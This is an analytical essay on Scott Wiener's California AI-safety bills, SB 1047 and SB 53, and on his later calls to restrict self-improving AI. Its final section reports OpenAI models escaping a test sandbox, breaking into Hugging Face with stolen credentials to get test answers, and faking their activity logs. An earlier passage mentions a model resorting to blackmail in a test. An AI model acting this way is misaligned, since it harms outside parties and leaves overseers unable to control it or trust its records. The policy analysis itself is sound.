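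Frazier mentioned a fear that the big labs would dominate the refining of the bill's definitions. Wiener answered that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it let them write their own rules. That is a good reply to the claim that big technology companies wanted SB 1047, but it is less persuasive about one company that negotiates while its rivals fight the bill. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* reported that the August amendments addressed concerns from critics including Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

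Wiener defended himself by saying he would listen to anyone with a reasonable idea. He praised Meta for discussing possible changes with him, and complained that Andreessen Horowitz preferred "to put a bunch of stuff on Twitter". Companies that offer amendments will have more influence on the result than those that don't, and it is hard to blame Wiener for that.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and the connection became an issue in Wiener's campaign for Congress the next year. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, says his campaign "received" more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Federal law does not allow contributions nearly that large to a candidate's campaign, so the group presumably spent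 the money independently on his behalf.

His opponents criticised the spending. The obvious worry is that Wiener will now help write rules for a company whose money helped elect him. He replied that the group had backed him for his record as the first legislator in the country to get AI regulation passed. That claim is too broad, since Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, more than a year before SB 53. Pho more carefully calls SB 53 the first major state law on AI safety.

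A better defence for Wiener is that he had been working on catastrophic risk since 2023, so money spent in 2026 cannot have bought his interest in it. The money might still affect what he does in Congress, although the proposals he has made since the election would restrict Anthropic's own research.

### From power grids to self-improving AI

In August 2024, Wiener talked about criminals using AI. In July 2025, while he was expanding SB 53, he cited OpenAI's rating of the bioweapons risk from its own technology and a test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. The bioweapons risk involves a person misusing AI, while the blackmail test showed harmful behavior by the model itself. The enacted SB 53 also listed a model's escape from human control among the catastrophic risks.

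In a May 2026 version of his campaign platform, Scott Wiener (2026) still gave the older examples of mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological or chemical weapons. But he also said that "transparency is not enough" and called for minimum safety standards, which SB 53 does not contain. By September, Pho (2026) had reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

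His warnings became much more urgent in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

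Many people took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve itself. Wiener called it "very concerning" in an interview hours after his victory. "We need to slow this down," he said, and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster". MIT Technology Review published the interview as *Nancy Pelosi's replacement is ready to regulate AI*, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

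He also backed requirements for testing, audits and a kill switch, which were all in SB 1047, though SB 53 imposes none of them. He wanted a powerful federal regulator too, and mentioned a proposal by Ro Khanna, a Bay Area congressman. TechCrunch reported that Khanna was among the members of Congress who had concerns about SB 1047 in 2024.

Wiener went further at an event in San Francisco on 3 December, which Axios covered in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026). He called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and said the government should block it until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do. He also wanted Congress to cap the computing power used for research, development and training, and to steer computing towards consumer products and safety research. He said Congress should act within its first 100 days because there was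 no time to spend "a year or two" working out what to do.

This is a change of position. In 2024 he told Piper that developers would not need an agency's permission to release a model, and he told Frazier that trying to eliminate risk could undermine innovation. Now he wants to stop a whole line of research, perhaps permanently, because of a danger much closer to the takeover stories he once put aside. The election may have encouraged him. *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026) reported that he and his opponent, Connie Chan, had clashed over who would regulate AI most aggressively. But he made his most drastic proposals a month after he had won. More likely, he was responding to new evidence. Wiener had always preferred to focus on dangers that people could already see, and METR had now measured AI speeding up AI research at a leading company.

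It is hard to decide what Wiener's proposal should block. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 Anthropic said Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its own software. If that counts as recursive self-improvement, Wiener is asking Congress to prohibit the way Anthropic already works. If the term covers only AI that improves itself without human direction, a ban might not stop the acceleration that alarmed him.

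## Interviews after the veto: the lessons of SB 1047 and the case for SB 53

Wiener was plainly angry when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed these objections while there was still time to amend the bill.

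A year later, Wiener told Zeff that the veto message had been "very comprehensive and thoughtful". He had reason to be polite, because SB 53 was on Newsom's desk and Zeff had asked what he wanted to say to the governor. On Scaling Laws, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Frazier called the message "a little muddled" about what Newsom wanted. Wiener did not defend it, and said he had never seen a longer veto message.

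His first complaint was only half fair. A bill can burden large models that people use for harmless purposes and still miss dangerous small ones, which is roughly what Newsom said. But the later praise was also too generous to SB 53. "The governor laid out a path, and we followed that path," Wiener told Zeff. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) had described the choice of threshold, whether by a model's cost and computing power or by its actual risks, as "key to the debate." SB 53 still selects models by computing power, so it doesn't cover a small, dangerous model. Wiener mainly changed what developers have to do, and for that he followed the working group's report.

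He has been more consistent about what the failure of SB 1047 achieved. Soon after the veto, he said in an interview quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that if the bill led to good policy, "that's a win in the long run". He also discussed the veto on KQED radio, in *Can California Still Lead on AI Regulation Following Newsom's Veto*. By 2025 he was describing the experience as "really rewarding" to Zeff and as "exceptionally painful" on Scaling Laws, where he added that he had lost supporters over it.

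### Why the fight grew

Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he had expected "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and some negotiation, but that SB 1047 became a "vessel" for everyone's hopes and anxieties. He said both opponents and supporters described a much bigger bill than the one he had written, though he gave no examples of supporters doing so.

Opponents also misdescribed SB 1047, claiming for example that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. But Andreessen Horowitz also objected to provisions the bill did contain, including the Attorney General's power to seek court orders. Wiener added to the confusion by making the bill sound smaller than it was. In July 2025 he still told a Capitol Weekly audience that it asked for "not much more than" the labs had already promised, but three months later, on Scaling Laws, he called it "a liability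 law".

Wiener answered the charge of secrecy by again citing the outline he had sent around in 2023. He did not blame people for ignoring it, he said, because they were busy running companies and may have assumed the bill would die. He said the silence lasted about three months after he introduced SB 1047, until a few large accelerationist accounts "had a meltdown about it on Twitter".

Wiener never accepted the charge, but he approached SB 53 differently. He began with CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, and waited for Newsom's working group before adding anything else. By his count, two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047, so sceptics helped define the problem before he wrote any duties for developers.

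### The polls

Wiener said he had felt good about public opinion throughout. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that polls showed support for SB 1047 "pushing 80%" statewide and even higher among tech workers, and that supporters and opponents had run some of the polling together. He did not name a pollster or say what the questions were. His office's statement on the veto had claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" without giving figures.

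Frazier was unimpressed by polls about AI, which he compared to asking people whether quasars will end the world: "no one knows, but it sounds scary".

The joke is a little unfair, since people can want companies to test their products without knowing how the products work. But a poll's wording matters a lot. Someone who hears that a bill requires safety tests for powerful AI has little reason to oppose it, and the dispute over SB 1047 was largely about penalties, open source and vague standards. A joint poll would be the best evidence, because each side would have checked the other's wording. Wiener did not say whether the figure near 80 percent came from the joint poll or from one that only supporters had designed.

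Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how much people cared, and a governor can veto a popular bill fairly safely if few voters will remember it. Earlier in the same conversation, Wiener said AI mattered less to his constituents than housing, some health care issues or even climate.

### From liability to disclosure

Wiener said SB 1047's approach "didn't fly." Under that bill, a developer that skipped its safety tests could have been liable if something went wrong. SB 53 would instead make companies tell the public what they were doing about catastrophic risk. He expected fear of a backlash to keep companies responsible, and employees to speak up if it did not. He explained that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a violation, while SB 53 also protects those who report a danger that breaks no law. The added protection matters because few laws govern the AI industry.

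Rozenshtein raised what he thought was a loophole, that a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed that it could, but said a company that had decided to "blow it off" would have to say so in public, and he predicted that very few would, if any.

SB 53 is stricter than Wiener said. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer has to write, implement and comply with a safety framework. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully announce that it had no such framework.

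Wiener had begun his answer by saying that developers with less than $500 million in revenue would have to disclose a summary of their safety policy or admit that they had none. Here he erred in the other direction, overstating what the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish, and a safety policy is not among them.

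The mistake matters because Rozenshtein based a constitutional defence of SB 53 on it. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can generally require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information. Rozenshtein suggested that SB 53 would pass this test because companies only had to report what they had already done. But a large developer that has never thought about catastrophic risk must now write a framework for it, so the defence is weaker than he assumed. Wiener preferred to argue that if safety disclosures violated free speech, so would the financial reports that companies file with federal regulators. He knew from experience that disclosure laws could fail in court. As a San Francisco supervisor, he had passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court.

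SB 53 has a different loophole. A large developer can write a framework that promises very little, and a cautious lawyer might well recommend this, since the state can fine a company for breaking its promises. Public embarrassment is supposed to prevent it, but the public sees only part of what companies write. Companies can redact trade secrets, and Wiener admitted that some might "redact out everything". The California Assembly's analysis also notes that late amendments removed public access to risk assessments of models used only inside a company. The summaries sent to the state are confidential.

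Whistleblowers may not fill the gap. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. Late amendments introduced this limit and also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on the older laws that Wiener considered inadequate.

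Companies found SB 53 easier to accept than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it. A Meta spokesperson told Zeff that it was a step towards balanced regulation, though it could be improved. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it a "victory for reasonable voices". Wiener said other large labs did not support the bill but were not "at war with it". He thought this was because SB 53 was more about transparency, whereas SB 1047 had been more about liability.

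Wiener is probably right, but this weakens his account of the 2024 fight as a dispute over a bill that didn't exist. If the companies objected less once the liability was gone, they had understood SB 1047 well enough to know what they disliked about it.

### Who should regulate frontier models?

OpenAI had written to Newsom that AI labs should only have to follow federal standards, and Zeff found this a funny thing to tell a state governor. Rozenshtein, a law professor in Minnesota, made a more disinterested case for federal rules. He was happy for states to regulate data centres, or the use of AI in hiring and renting. But he argued that the way Anthropic or OpenAI builds its next model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and that California can regulate these companies largely because they happened to start there. "Isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" he asked. He thought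 SB 53 was legal, but asked whether it made sense for one state to set such rules.

Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place to regulate AI and that fifty different sets of rules would be a nuisance, but he did not expect Congress to act. It had passed no general data privacy law and no net neutrality law, although California had passed both in 2018. He conceded that Democrats in Washington had done little about technology either. At Capitol Weekly, he had joked that he had a bridge to sell anyone who believed a federal AI law was coming. He argued that until Congress acts, a state can set terms for companies that do business with its residents.

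Rozenshtein asked who should decide, and Wiener mostly answered with a prediction of who would. That prediction has held up well. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Wiener's answer is also a good reason for California not to wait, but it does not explain why Californians should have more say than anyone else over a technology that affects everyone. He added that a state so dominant in innovation should also lead on safety, which was close to the arrangement Rozenshtein was objecting to.

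Frazier also asked why California, which objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders, should write AI rules that it hopes will change companies' behaviour nationwide. Wiener said there was a huge difference between imprisoning someone from another state and setting conditions for a company that operates in yours. That is a reasonable distinction. He also said that it was bad to jail people for helping with abortions and good to protect the public from chemical weapons, but a Texas legislator who opposes abortion could use the same argument for the Texas law.

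Wiener objected most strongly to preemption without regulation, in which Congress overrides state laws and puts nothing in their place. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. After President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state AI laws, Wiener called preemption without regulation "absurd" in Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026). He offered SB 53 as a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

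SB 53 itself prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Wiener can defend this because the state replaced local rules with its own. It is harder to reconcile with what he said after his election in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that he opposes broad federal preemption because states serve as laboratories, an argument cities could also make for themselves.

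### Worst cases in building and in AI

In the questions after his Capitol Weekly speech, Wiener criticized California for being too cautious, minutes after he had quoted a warning about chemical and biological weapons to explain why he was expanding SB 53. The moderator, Rich Ehisen, had asked about a new exemption for advanced manufacturing from the California Environmental Quality Act, which opponents of a project can use to delay it in court. Some people feared that the exemption would bring factories to poor neighbourhoods. "We legislate for the worst case scenario," Wiener replied. Because something bad might be built, he said, the state makes it impossible to do anything good.

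Wiener often says that he wants to reduce the risks of AI, not eliminate them. He told Zeff that the ceiling might fall down even if you never left your basement. This distinction does not resolve the tension, because defenders of environmental review could also say that they only want to reduce risk.

The details of his complaint help him more. He objected that anyone who could afford a lawyer could tie up a project for five years, and his examples included a food bank, a child care centre and a plan for bike lanes. His AI bills applied to a handful of very expensive models and did not give a company's opponents a similar way to delay a release. He also wanted factories to still go through the normal permit process, while SB 1047 required no permission to release a model. The worst case for AI is also much worse, since an engineered virus could kill people all over the world, while a badly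 placed factory can make a neighbourhood sick.

SB 53 is therefore compatible with his views on building. SB 1047 is less clearly compatible, since it prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models and let the Attorney General sue. His December 2026 demand that the government block self-improving AI until strong guardrails exist is much harder to reconcile with those views. Such a ban would stop useful research along with dangerous research, which is what he accuses California of doing to housing. To defend it, he would have to show that the danger is large and likely enough to justify the loss, and saying that life is about risk would not help him do that.

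### The OpenAI hack

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, then moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models, might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods.

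Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. According to Mission Local, METR found that about 700 AI agents had taken part and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and the hack had happened during an evaluation.

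The officials may have read the law too narrowly. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies even if no one is injured, and it exempts only tests meant to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the faked logs might have fallen under the rule, although the state would still have had to decide that they showed a high enough risk.

The requirement of actual harm, at least, was deliberate. The California Assembly's analysis lists this requirement, which applies to certain categories of incident, among the late amendments. When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

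Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has a good case, because the bill would have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that models stealing test answers had not made mass casualties or $500 million in damage any more likely, because these models had escaped, attacked an outside company and falsified records.

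SB 1047's annual audits might have made a bigger difference than its reporting rule. After the hack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An audit under SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the attack, but OpenAI could not have excluded its safeguards from the audit.

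The hack also tested Wiener's hope that publicity would discipline companies. On Scaling Laws, he had predicted "pretty good compliance" with SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. The embarrassment that followed does seem to have influenced OpenAI. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to toughen a law it had opposed.

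Newsom also changed course. In September he told state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, outside safety evaluators, and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of a model (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He published the results in November. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) led with the kill switch, which had been in the bill he vetoed.

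Wiener told Mission Local that events had vindicated him. He was right about models escaping control, which critics had dismissed as science fiction, but the hack is much weaker evidence for his warnings of mass casualties. Mission Local also lists him among those who now think that abandoning SB 1047 was a mistake. In July he had still told KQED that SB 53 was strong, and described it as a meaningful bill that Newsom "would sign". The two views are compatible, because Wiener had already put the stronger bill on the governor's desk once, and in 2025 his realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably another veto.
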